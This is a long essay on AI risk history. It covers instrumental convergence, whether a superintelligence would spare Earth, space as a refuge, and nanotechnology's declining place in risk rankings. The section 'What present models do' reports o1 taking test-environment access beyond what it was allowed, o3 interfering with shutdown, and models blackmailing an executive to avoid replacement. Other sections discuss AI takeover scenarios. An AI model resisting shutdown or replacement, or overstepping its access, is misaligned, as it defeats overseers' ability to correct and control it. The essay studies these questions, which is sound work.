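Tipler had reasoned about cost in the same way. Bostrom had commented on Hanson's paper, which discusses Tipler's work, so there is good evidence that Bostrom knew the debate about aliens when he wrote about AI. But he credits the convergence argument itself to Omohundro's "pioneering papers", and there is no evidence that Omohundro got it from writers on space.

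Bostrom's argument avoids an old objection to Tipler's. When Tipler described life filling every available niche, a critic named Harrison told The Independent that this assumed extraterrestrials have the same motives as humans. Bostrom's machine has no human motives, and his argument works best if its goal is something no human would want. But he gave up an advantage that Tipler and Hanson had, since their arguments allowed most aliens to stay at home as long as a few did not. If there is only one AI, the argument depends on that AI's goal.

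In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one mind would become more powerful than all others. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson doubted that a small team or a single machine could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers and led a brilliant team for years, but never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving mind would be different. He added that a mind more powerful than all others would not necessarily treat people badly, since that depends on what it ultimately values. In Hanson's view of the space frontier, values matter little in the long run, because competition replaces them.

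### Two paperclip makers

Bostrom's paperclip example works very differently for two goals that sound almost alike. Suppose first that a machine wants as many paperclips as possible, counts each clip equally, and has no rivals. It is considering whether to send a probe that would use up material for c clips and has a probability q of reaching a planet with material for N clips. It should launch if

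qN > c.

Tipler's slow probe has a payload of 1,000 tons and needs about 10,000 times that mass at launch, mostly fuel. At one gram per clip, the machine could have made ten trillion clips from that mass instead. A planet as heavy as Mercury would yield about 3 × 10²⁶ clips if all of its matter were usable, so the launch is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than about one in 33 trillion. A machine like this would keep launching probes until it ran out of reachable planets.

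Suppose a machine's only goal is to maximize the probability that one paperclip exists. It makes a clip and is 99.9 percent sure of having succeeded. Bostrom pointed out, using an order for 32 clips, that even a machine with such a limited goal could go on forever, checking its work and then checking the checks. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.0009 to the probability and the second adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine with no other goal would use any amount of material to get the next one.

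However, the machine would stop after six checks if it lost just one billionth of a point of utility for each, because the seventh would gain only 0.9 billionths. It would stop at once if its designers had asked for only 99.9 percent certainty. Expansion might even work against it, because a self-copying probe whose instructions changed on the way, as Benford feared, could come back and threaten the clip. Bostrom similarly noted that an all-powerful agent might avoid technologies that could undermine its stability.

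Time limits matter as well as quantities. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible by the end of the year would have no use for other stars, because the nearest is more than four light years away, but it might still have a use for every steelworks on Earth. Merely valuing the future less does not remove the reason to expand into space. Bostrom showed that an agent that discounts future gains at a steady rate also discounts the resources it will spend to obtain them, so each later launch can still be worthwhile.

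The argument for unlimited expansion works only if the AI has a goal with no upper limit or deadline, or a limited goal with no penalty for extra precautions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists exceptions to the drives, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and calls them "pathological cases". But everyday tasks with a budget and a deadline are also exceptions, at least to the argument for unlimited expansion.

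### Do most goals lead to seeking power?

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the convergence argument for simplified environments. An agent moves between states, a reward function gives each state a value, and the agent follows the best policy for that function. Suppose one button switches the agent off and another lets it choose among nine other final states. If all ten rewards are drawn at random in the same way, the second button leads to the highest one nine times in ten. For most reward functions, an agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore avoid being switched off. The theorems extend this to any environment where, after relabelling the states, one choice leaves open everything the other does and more.

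This was an advance on stories about chess robots, but it counts possible goals and does not describe the goals engineers would give a machine. It also concerns policies that maximize their reward function perfectly. Training an AI with rewards does not guarantee that it will seek those rewards, let alone perfectly, as Turner himself has stressed.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses similar tools and reaches a less alarming conclusion. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, and finds that it will lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open later. He does not find that it is more likely than not to choose survival, greater intelligence or more resources. Random desires can be about anything, including how much matter the agent controls, so an agent is as likely to dislike owning Jupiter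 as to like it.

Gallow's results for single decisions leave out much of what Bostrom meant, because resources are useful mainly for later decisions. For sequences of decisions, Gallow finds a preference for keeping options open, and matter and energy usually give an agent more options, though how many more depends on how the decisions are modeled. Neither set of results can establish that a real AI would expand into space, because both assume goals picked at random, while people choose goals for machines deliberately.

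Other critics deny that the argument describes AI programs at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that no existing AI technique produces goals like ours, and that optimization algorithms would not be dangerous in the way Omohundro describes even if we spoke of them as having goals. This is right about chess programs. They only search through positions on a board, so even one with unlimited computing power wouldn't try to steal money or buy a faster computer. The argument is less reassuring about AI agents that can browse, write code and spend money, because they can take actions that get them more computing power.

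Drexler's 2019 objection, that powerful AI need not have open-ended aims, still applies. An AI service that designs a bridge has no more use for the planet Mercury than a human engineer does. Any open-ended aims would belong to the people or firms that buy the services. Some of these buyers might well want to expand into space indefinitely, but expansion would then be a matter of politics and law, as it was for O'Neill.

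### What present models do

OpenAI's 2024 safety report on the model o1 describes a small case of resource-seeking. During a computer-security exercise, the system that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model obtained wider access to the test environment than it was meant to have, and used it to finish the task. OpenAI connected this to instrumental convergence, but it was one incident, and the model took the access for a specific purpose.

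Experiments published in 2025 mostly tested whether models would act to keep themselves running. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in seven. These results fit Omohundro's prediction that a system will resist being turned off if it has work left to do. They also fit a simpler explanation, that training had rewarded o3 for getting past obstacles and the first set of instructions made no exception for the shutdown.

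Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick in 12 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models attempted blackmail.

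Instrumental convergence seems to explain only part of this behavior. A model has a reason to resist replacement, since it cannot pursue its goal once replaced. But many models still resorted to blackmail, though less often, when the researchers assured them that the replacement would have the same goal. An agent that valued its own survival only as a means would have had no reason to do so. The models may have been imitating characters in stories, or may have placed some value on continuing to run. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

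These percentages describe old models, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The results are still evidence against the critics' view that AI systems could never fight to keep their access or continue operating. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would expand into space. A model that resists shutdown to finish a set of problems resembles the machine with a deadline, which has no use for other stars. To expand into space, an AI would need a goal that more resources always help it achieve, the ability to pursue that goal for centuries, and no rivals or owners able to stop it. A more relevant test would be to let a model complete its task, offer it more computing power at almost no cost, and see whether it keeps collecting it.

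## Would intelligent machines leave for space and spare the Earth?

An AI that could always use more resources would find nearly all of them away from Earth. Some people find this reassuring, because machines with the whole solar system to use might leave one small planet alone. Others hope to leave Earth themselves, so that a settlement on Mars or in orbit would survive whatever happened on Earth. Both hopes depend on outward migration, the expectation that people or machines will move into space.

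### Moravec's departing machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to leave Earth. His 1988 book *Mind Children* described a "postbiological" world in which people have given way to their artificial descendants. He summarized the idea at the 1993 symposium where Vinge spoke about the Singularity, in a talk that NASA printed in the proceedings. He predicted that robots with the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine" would arrive between 2000 and 2010. Later robots would learn like mammals, then model the world like monkeys, and by 2040 they would reason. After 2050, their successors would be able to replace people in every essential job.

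Machines can work in a vacuum, and the solar system has far more energy and raw material than the Earth. Moravec therefore expected production to move outward, "leaving behind a nature preserve subsidized from space". In a panel discussion, he said that companies would automate until they had no human staff, from the factory floor to the president, and that their taxes would support everybody else. At first they would compete for people's money, which they would need to buy land and materials. Later they would compete for unclaimed territory, probably in space, and their dealings with people would become a tiny part of what they did. When Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said the machines would compete against humans, Moravec replied that humans were "out of the game".

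Myron Krueger, a virtual-reality pioneer on the panel, saw no reason for the machines to compete. He suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless somebody programmed them otherwise. Moravec answered that as long as companies varied, those that expanded most would come to dominate. Hanson made a similar argument about space colonists five years later.

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec added a legal arrangement. People who wanted to enhance themselves beyond human limits would give up their right to live on Earth and get a severance payment to set themselves up in space.

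His essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" makes the nature preserve look temporary. It appears in the proceedings of the 1993 symposium as the text for a workshop he led. In the essay, robots spread out until little frontier remains, then compete by making more efficient use of the matter they already have. Some earn their living by turning undeveloped parts of the universe into computers, and a nature preserve would be one of those undeveloped parts. In one scenario from the workshop notes, the machines make a deal with humanity in which they take all of the Earth's material, including human bodies, and give people an "improved" simulated world to live in.

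The asteroids would not supply such an economy for long. The asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. An industry that doubled every year, like the NASA team's lunar factory, would need another Earth's worth of material within about 11 years of using up the belt. The Earth has roughly half the rock and metal in the inner solar system. The giant planets have much more matter, but most of it is hydrogen and helium, and it is harder to lift out.

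Moravec was not very troubled by any of this, because he thought of the machines as family. He argued that people inherit both DNA and culture, and that the cultural part is already much larger. Once robots were fully intelligent, culture could carry on without biology. Such robots, "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", would be the children of our minds. Anyone who felt left out could join them by moving their mind into a computer.

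Yet competition, as Moravec describes it, would erode those shared values. "Pigs in Cyberspace" compares a human mind in a computer to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, the mind has to discard its simulated body and then its human ways of thinking, until nothing human remains. The resulting minds care no more about human concerns than people do about those of bacteria. Accepting that machines will outlast humanity does not mean accepting that they will destroy the Earth while people still live on it. Carol Stoker, a Mars researcher on the panel, asked whether a world in which machines had put people out of business was "where we want to be". Moravec thought people might enjoy having as much free time as hunter-gatherers.

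### A hole in the Dyson sphere

A more recent version of this hope is common among effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. Arnault won't send you that money just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise won't spare the Earth just because it would lose so little.

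This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because eight billion people could ask Arnault for $77.18, and giving it to all of them would cost over $600 billion, while an AI would have only one home planet to spare.

A hole would not be enough by itself, either. If the sphere were smaller than the Earth's orbit, its waste heat would give the Earth about as much energy as the Sun used to. Direct sunlight through the hole would double the total. Temperature rises with the fourth root of energy, so the Earth would warm by about 19 percent on the absolute scale, or more than 50 degrees Celsius, which would kill nearly everyone. The AI could prevent this using few of its resources, for example with a filter that reflected infrared, but it would have to do so on purpose.

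An AI might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 post, points out that the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and building computers takes mass. The Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI able to mine the Sun would lose little by leaving the Earth intact. But the Earth would then need another source of light. A reader who commented on the post was baffled by how casually people discuss such plans, and expected that most humans would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies.

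### How much would an AI have to care?

The low cost of sparing the Earth does matter if the AI cares about people even slightly. Suppose its goals give a weight w to keeping the Earth habitable, and the rest of the weight to something that grows in proportion to the resources it controls. If sparing the Earth costs a fraction c of those resources, the AI will do it when

w > c(1 − w),

which for small numbers is practically the same as w > c. If sunlight is the only cost, a weight of one part in two billion is enough. Waiting is cheap as well. An AI that lost ten years by building its factories elsewhere would lose a hundred-millionth of a future lasting a billion years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI might well care about people this much. Companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so a faint regard for humans seems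 more likely than it would be in a mind with random goals.

However, a weight that small is easy to cancel. An AI might have an equally faint reason to get rid of people, such as curiosity about how they work, and then the two would balance. Sunlight may not be the main cost either, because people left alone could build a rival AI or try to switch this one off. An AI with competitors might not be able to spare ten years. And it might care about something close to human survival that is not quite what humans want. Here is what happens to the Earth under different assumptions:

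| The AI's values | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An open-ended goal and no concern for people | It uses the Earth |
| A limited goal and no concern for people | It may never need the Earth, but may still harm people who get in its way |
| Slight concern for people living as they do now | It spares the Earth if that costs less than the concern is worth |
| Slight concern that copies of people would satisfy | It scans everyone and uses the Earth, as in Moravec's deal |

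An AI could trade with people without caring about them, but they would need something to sell. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault for an Oreo cookie, which he could buy for less elsewhere. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided neither can take what the other has. Even then, the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. On Bostrom's figures for computing, the sunlight that falls on the Earth could run about 4.5 quadrillion simulated human minds, more than half a million for each person alive. Eight billion people would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than the work of all those minds.

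Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI having at least one open-ended goal and practically no regard for living people. His opponents' argument depends on the AI's regard, though tiny, being aimed at the right thing and strong enough to outweigh whatever danger people pose to it. Nobody can yet inspect a model and find a preference of one part in two billion, so I would not rely on one being there.

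### Space as a refuge

People first proposed fleeing to space to escape gray goo. In August 1997 Anders Sandberg told the extropians' list that space was the only really proven defence against it. In *NANO*, Yudkowsky (1997) answered with a plan to evacuate the planet. Whoever first developed nanotechnology, "Drexler (for example)", would disable all nuclear weapons, hide in a fortress, and use the new machines to turn every city into a space colony. The colonies would orbit the Sun at least 10 million miles from any planet and 100,000 miles from one another. The developer would then release the technology to everyone and abdicate.

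The distances between colonies were meant to protect them from goo. On a planet, goo can grow into what Yudkowsky called a "sea" and overwhelm any defence by sheer quantity. Between colonies, it would have little to consume and would have to travel as spores, which each colony could fight off. He acknowledged that one colony might be able to destroy a thousand others in a first strike, that some would kill themselves with foolish experiments, and that the evacuation would need a dictator. Marlow (2004) still called settling other worlds the "surest path to survival" in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to a thriller about nanotechnology.

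Drexler had been more sceptical, warning in *Engines of Creation* that running away was a fragile defence. It works only if nothing follows you, and a pursuer with better engines soon makes up for a late start. A ship that left at 30 kilometres a second, the speed of Tipler's slow probe, would be a tenth of a light year away after 1,000 years. A probe launched then at 99 percent of the speed of light would catch it in 37 days.

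Settlements protect much better against disasters that stay in one place. Suppose, generously, that the 14 percentage points of extinction risk attributed to causes other than AI in the 2008 Oxford survey all came from disasters that strike each world independently. With a second self-sufficient world, the chance of losing both to such disasters would be 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2 percent. The total risk would fall from 19 percent to about 7 percent, and AI would account for most of the remaining risk.

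Self-sufficiency is hard to achieve. A colony that imports its microchips from Earth will not outlast the Earth for long, which is the problem of closure that the NASA team faced in its plans for the Moon. The Space Review observes that the modern economy has moved away from self-sufficiency, spreading production over thousands of plants that stop when parts arrive late. The science writer Adam Becker doubts that even a terrible disaster would make the Earth less hospitable than Mars. In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, he adds that Elon Musk's colonists would depend on Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, for air.

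### What Hassabis told Musk

The best-known exchange about space as a refuge from AI took place at SpaceX in 2012, between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had just met at a conference. The fullest account is in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), who interviewed Hassabis. In the factory canteen, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to those threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

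The remark that people usually repeat comes from a *New York Times* history of OpenAI, which Gizmodo quotes, and is not in Isaacson's account. In the *Times* version, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" and destroy humanity there too. AI is another reason to go to Mars if it is just one more threat on the list, but going offers no protection if AI can follow people there. Both accounts say that Hassabis raised AI as a threat and that Musk was left speechless, so that much is probably right, but the exact words are uncertain.

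The warning that an AI could pursue colonists to Mars is sound. Colonists need several months to get there, while a program can travel by radio in 22 minutes or less if a computer there can run it. A colony that relies on software for its air supply would have many such computers.

Musk did not draw that conclusion for some time, if he ever did. In 2023 he told Isaacson that because of AI, getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and that he was starting an AI company to make AI safe. World of Weird Things' *musk's fear of "woke a.i." might have killed his martian dreams* (2025) repeats a claim by the investor Peter Thiel that Musk had given up on reaching Mars in his lifetime after talking to Hassabis. The claim is second-hand, comes from a hostile blog, and is hard to reconcile with what Musk has said since. According to Fortune (2026), he argued at Davos in January 2026 that preserving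 humanity was urgent because there is probably no other intelligent life.

### Welcoming the successors

Moravec's idea of machines as heirs still has supporters, including Google co-founder Larry Page. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Isaacson, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people. He said it would just be the next stage of evolution, and that a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious human. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of their own species, which Musk admitted. Yet in 2014, Fortune (2023) reports, Page praised Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity".

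Even if Page is right about the value of conscious machines, it doesn't follow that they should be allowed to replace us. If the Earth gets half a billionth of the Sun's light, machines would gain almost nothing by taking that share, and eight billion people would lose everything. Someone who values human and machine minds equally should want the machines to use the rest of the light and leave the Earth's share to people.

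Musk has moved some way towards Page's position. He used to warn that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts up a computer's main one. By October 2026 he was saying that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). In an interview published on 1 December, he said he was still on the human side. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he hopes that a superintelligent AI will look after people, and he proposes storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space.

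Even the strongest current opponents of building superintelligence accept expansion into space but object to the hurry. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares agree that life from Earth "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". Hassabis, who once warned Musk about intelligent machines, now presents space travel as one of their benefits. Wilkins reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025) that Hassabis expects AI to let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030.

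### Data centres in orbit

The plan closest to Moravec's today is to put AI computers in orbit for commercial reasons. According to Timewell, Musk regards energy as the biggest bottleneck for AI. He wants to use SpaceX's Starship rocket to launch clusters of AI chips powered by giant solar panels, which would yield about five times as much power as panels on the ground. That figure is reasonable, since sunlight in space delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, while a sunny place on Earth averages perhaps 250 once nights and clouds are included.

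Cooling a computer is harder in a vacuum, because it can lose heat only by radiation. A radiator panel at 60 degrees Celsius emits about 700 watts per square metre from each side. In addition to its solar panels, a 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need at least 70,000 square metres of radiators, about the area of ten football pitches.

None of this would move AI away from people in the sense that Moravec meant. The computers would go into orbit because electricity is expensive on the ground, but their paying customers would still be on Earth. Drexler's laboratories in space were for quarantine, whereas an orbital data centre is useful only if it constantly exchanges data with the Earth. An AI running in one could send an email or hack into a bank as easily as an AI on the ground, and nobody could walk in and unplug it.

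## Why did nanotechnology stop being the main danger, and where does it survive?

An AI in an orbital data centre could send an email, but it would need other means to build a factory or fight a war. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk have supposed it would use molecular nanotechnology. Around 2000, many people in the same circles thought nanotechnology itself might be the greatest danger of the century, with or without AI.

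### The change in ranking

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists eleven kinds of sudden disaster that might wipe out humanity, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered diseases, and an accidental release of gray goo. Bostrom meant the order as a starting point for discussion. The ranking also understates his worry about AI, because flawed superintelligence appears again in a separate list of futures that waste most of humanity's potential.

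Bostrom put misuse first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to develop than a defence against it. Replicators would also be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare materials or large factories. He thought other countries might have to attack a country preemptively if it refused controls on assemblers. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about data centres. Bostrom had presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud and Hanson for comments, so he developed his ranking among people who already took assemblers seriously.

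Six years later, participants at a conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for extinction through nanotechnological weapons was 5 percent, the same as for superintelligent AI (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The median for extinction through a nanotechnology accident was 0.5 percent. Participants thought nanotechnological weapons were more likely than AI to cause smaller disasters, with a 25 percent chance of killing at least a million people and a 10 percent chance of killing at least a billion, against 10 and 5 percent for AI. The AI figure is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so participants apparently expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone.

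Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered, and they excluded blank responses, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. On its last morning they could hear Yudkowsky speak about AI, followed by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix on molecular manufacturing.

By 2020 nanotechnology was no longer listed as a separate risk. In *The Precipice*, published that year, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord grouped it with dystopian societies, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 50 for the whole group, and at about one in ten for badly aligned AI.

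A 2022 forecasting tournament had no separate question about nanotechnology. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters spent four months making estimates and trying to persuade one another. They included experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The tournament had separate questions on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids, but nanotechnology could count only towards the total risk. The superforecasters' medians for these four causes add up to about 8 percent, and their median for a catastrophe of any kind was about 9 percent. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, but the small gap suggests that the superforecasters thought a nanotechnology catastrophe unlikely. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reports that the participants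 disagreed most about AI and hardly moved closer together.

| Estimate | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: rank among sudden causes of extinction | Misuse 1st, accident 6th | 4th |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: median chance of extinction by 2100 | Weapons 5%, accident 0.5% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Part of a group given 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Tournament, 2022: median chance that a catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | No question | Superforecasters 2%, experts 12% |

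Different people answered different questions, so the table cannot show how far anyone's opinion moved. The tournament's AI estimates are also old, since it closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. But the dates still help test explanations, because researchers had not yet lost interest in nanotechnology by the summer of 2008.

### Public alarm and the quarrel over chemistry

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared the danger that their products might copy themselves, and he asked researchers to consider giving up the most dangerous work. According to Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, gray goo had not really reached the public before Joy's essay, although *Engines of Creation* had been out for fourteen years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating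 Machines* reports that by late 2003 Joy had moved closer to Drexler's position and wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

Alarm of this kind probably had a more lasting effect on scientists who needed public money than on nanotechnology's place in the rankings, which it should have raised. President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative three months before the essay appeared, and its supporters did not want voters to connect it with the end of the world.

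One of those supporters was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so neighbouring atoms as well as the one being placed. Smalley thought an assembler would need a "finger" to control each of them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach in the right place.

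Drexler replied in open letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published with Smalley's answers in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring reactive molecules together in the right position without holding every atom, he argued, and his machines would also position molecules, but mechanically. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they do it in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not work in water. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

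Smalley's objection about fingers was weak, since cells build molecules without them, but his question about water was a good one. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* points out that Drexler's most persuasive evidence has always been that cells contain working molecular machines. But he wanted to build with stiff materials such as diamond, which no cell does. His book *Nanosystems* has calculations for such machines, but these could not satisfy a chemist who wanted to see the reaction.

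Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which uses a newer name for molecular manufacturing, found no scientific consensus on whether it is possible. None of the specialists the foundation interviewed called the exchange of letters conclusive. Drexler complained that critics had attacked a "universal" assembler that could make anything, when he had written in 1986 that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. But he had also written that they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, so the critics' mistake is understandable.

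### How the money went elsewhere

In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to fund nanotechnology research and a study of its safety. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the study was to cover self-replicating machines, defences against them, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture things. The National Academy of Sciences published the resulting report in 2006, with four pages on Drexler's kind of manufacturing. The report identified no specific errors in his calculations, but said nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be. It recommended funding experiments that might answer those questions.

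Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and the early results included sunscreens and tennis balls. Reason's *Premature Prophets*, another review of McCray's history, quotes a physicist who in 2006 called Drexler "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". In 2015 the federal government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but there was no focused effort to build assemblers or anything like them. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135.

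A technology that hardly anyone is trying to build is less urgent, whether or not it is possible. But Joy's essay, Smalley's letters and the narrowing of the law do not by themselves explain the decline in concern about nanotechnology. All three came before 2008, when respondents to the Oxford survey still rated nanotechnological weapons as highly as AI. The respondents may have thought that Smalley was wrong, or that another country would do the work.

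### Gray goo becomes slower and less necessary

In 2000 Robert Freitas, who had helped to design NASA's lunar factory, estimated how fast replicators could consume the living world, a speed limited in part by waste heat. He assumed that converting a kilogram of living matter would release about 100 million joules. The Earth has roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter by dry weight, so converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules, about what the Earth receives from the Sun in a week. Ball mentions an estimate that replicators could do this in three or four hours. At that speed they would give off more than 40 times the heat the Earth gets from sunlight.

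Replicators could avoid attention only by working slowly. Freitas calculated that if they warmed the planet by about 4 degrees Celsius, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That would leave time to respond if somebody was watching and had a defence ready. Freitas still considered replicators dangerous and called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves outside a laboratory, though he wanted computer simulations of them to continue.

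Drexler's own later argument, that factories of specialized machines would make free-living replicators unnecessary, did more to separate nanotechnology from gray goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, pointed out that a free-living replicator would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own instructions and digest whatever it found, all in one tiny device. Machines fixed inside a factory need none of these abilities. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he said that such factories posed no risk of large-scale accidents, and that anything dangerous they made would have to be made on purpose. Dario Amodei, then the foundation's scientific adviser, was one of its two representatives in that conversation.

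Drexler also told them that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, if it had enough power and cooling. In 1986 he had given the same time for an assembler to copy itself. So he had dropped the idea of an escaping replicator but kept the copying speed that made Gubrud worry about an arms race. Phoenix gave the example of a much slower factory, which would take a day to copy itself but could still produce a billion factories in a month, according to notes of his conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014).

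This explains why people lost interest in accidents, which had never been near the top of the list. Bostrom had ranked deliberate misuse first, and neither Freitas's heat limit nor Drexler's factories would stop a government that wanted weapons. Phoenix and Drexler also thought people should worry more about military competition than about runaway replicators.

### Late nanotechnology and early AI

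Between 2008 and 2020, AI began to work while nanotechnology failed to arrive. Yudkowsky had once expected a nanotechnological war by 2015, but no one had built an assembler by then. That year, Drexler did not expect advanced factories within a decade, though he thought a well-organized programme might build them in that time. Meanwhile, neural networks learned to recognize images, beat the best human players at Go and write fairly convincing prose. The dates fit this explanation better than the others, although they cannot show why any particular person changed their mind.

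In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2022 profile from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ben Snodin guesses that advanced nanotechnology has a 4 to 5 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20 to 70 percent chance of being possible in principle. If we take the middle of the second range, the chance of it arriving by 2040 would be only about one in ten even if we knew it was possible. Snodin estimated that the equivalent of one full-time person worldwide was working on strategy for it.

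Some of the change in ranking may come from how people label the risk. 80,000 Hours notes that automated research could bring nanotechnology much sooner, but that such research would transform the world anyway. Someone who expects AI to invent nanotechnology may count a disaster with nanotechnological weapons as an AI disaster. Their estimate of AI risk would then include some of the danger from nanotechnology, but nobody could tell how much.

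### Nanotechnology as a tool for AI

Yudkowsky had already combined AI and nanotechnology in his 1999 story about a friendly AI that makes an assembler in a basement laboratory. His chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", explains why an AI might want an assembler. An AI that thinks much faster than people would find human hands and factories very slow, so it would look for faster equipment. Yudkowsky's main example was molecular nanotechnology. He imagined an AI that designs proteins, gets people to make them without knowing what they are for, and uses them to build better machines. He thought this might take about a week.

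In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published online in June 2022, Yudkowsky told a similar story with a worse ending. The AI's machines build "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic replicators made of diamond-like material, which spread around the world and kill everybody at once. He called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because a mind much smarter than his would presumably think of something better.

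A physicist who writes as titotal investigated "diamondoid bacteria" in 2023 and concluded that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase. The closest real research was on building diamond a few atoms at a time with the tip of a microscope. Freitas and Merkle had simulated the necessary reactions, and Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham received a British grant to test some of them. His group moved individual atoms on silicon but did not build diamond, and research in the area had since largely stopped. Titotal thought even a very intelligent AI would need many years of experiments to get from there to a working replicator.

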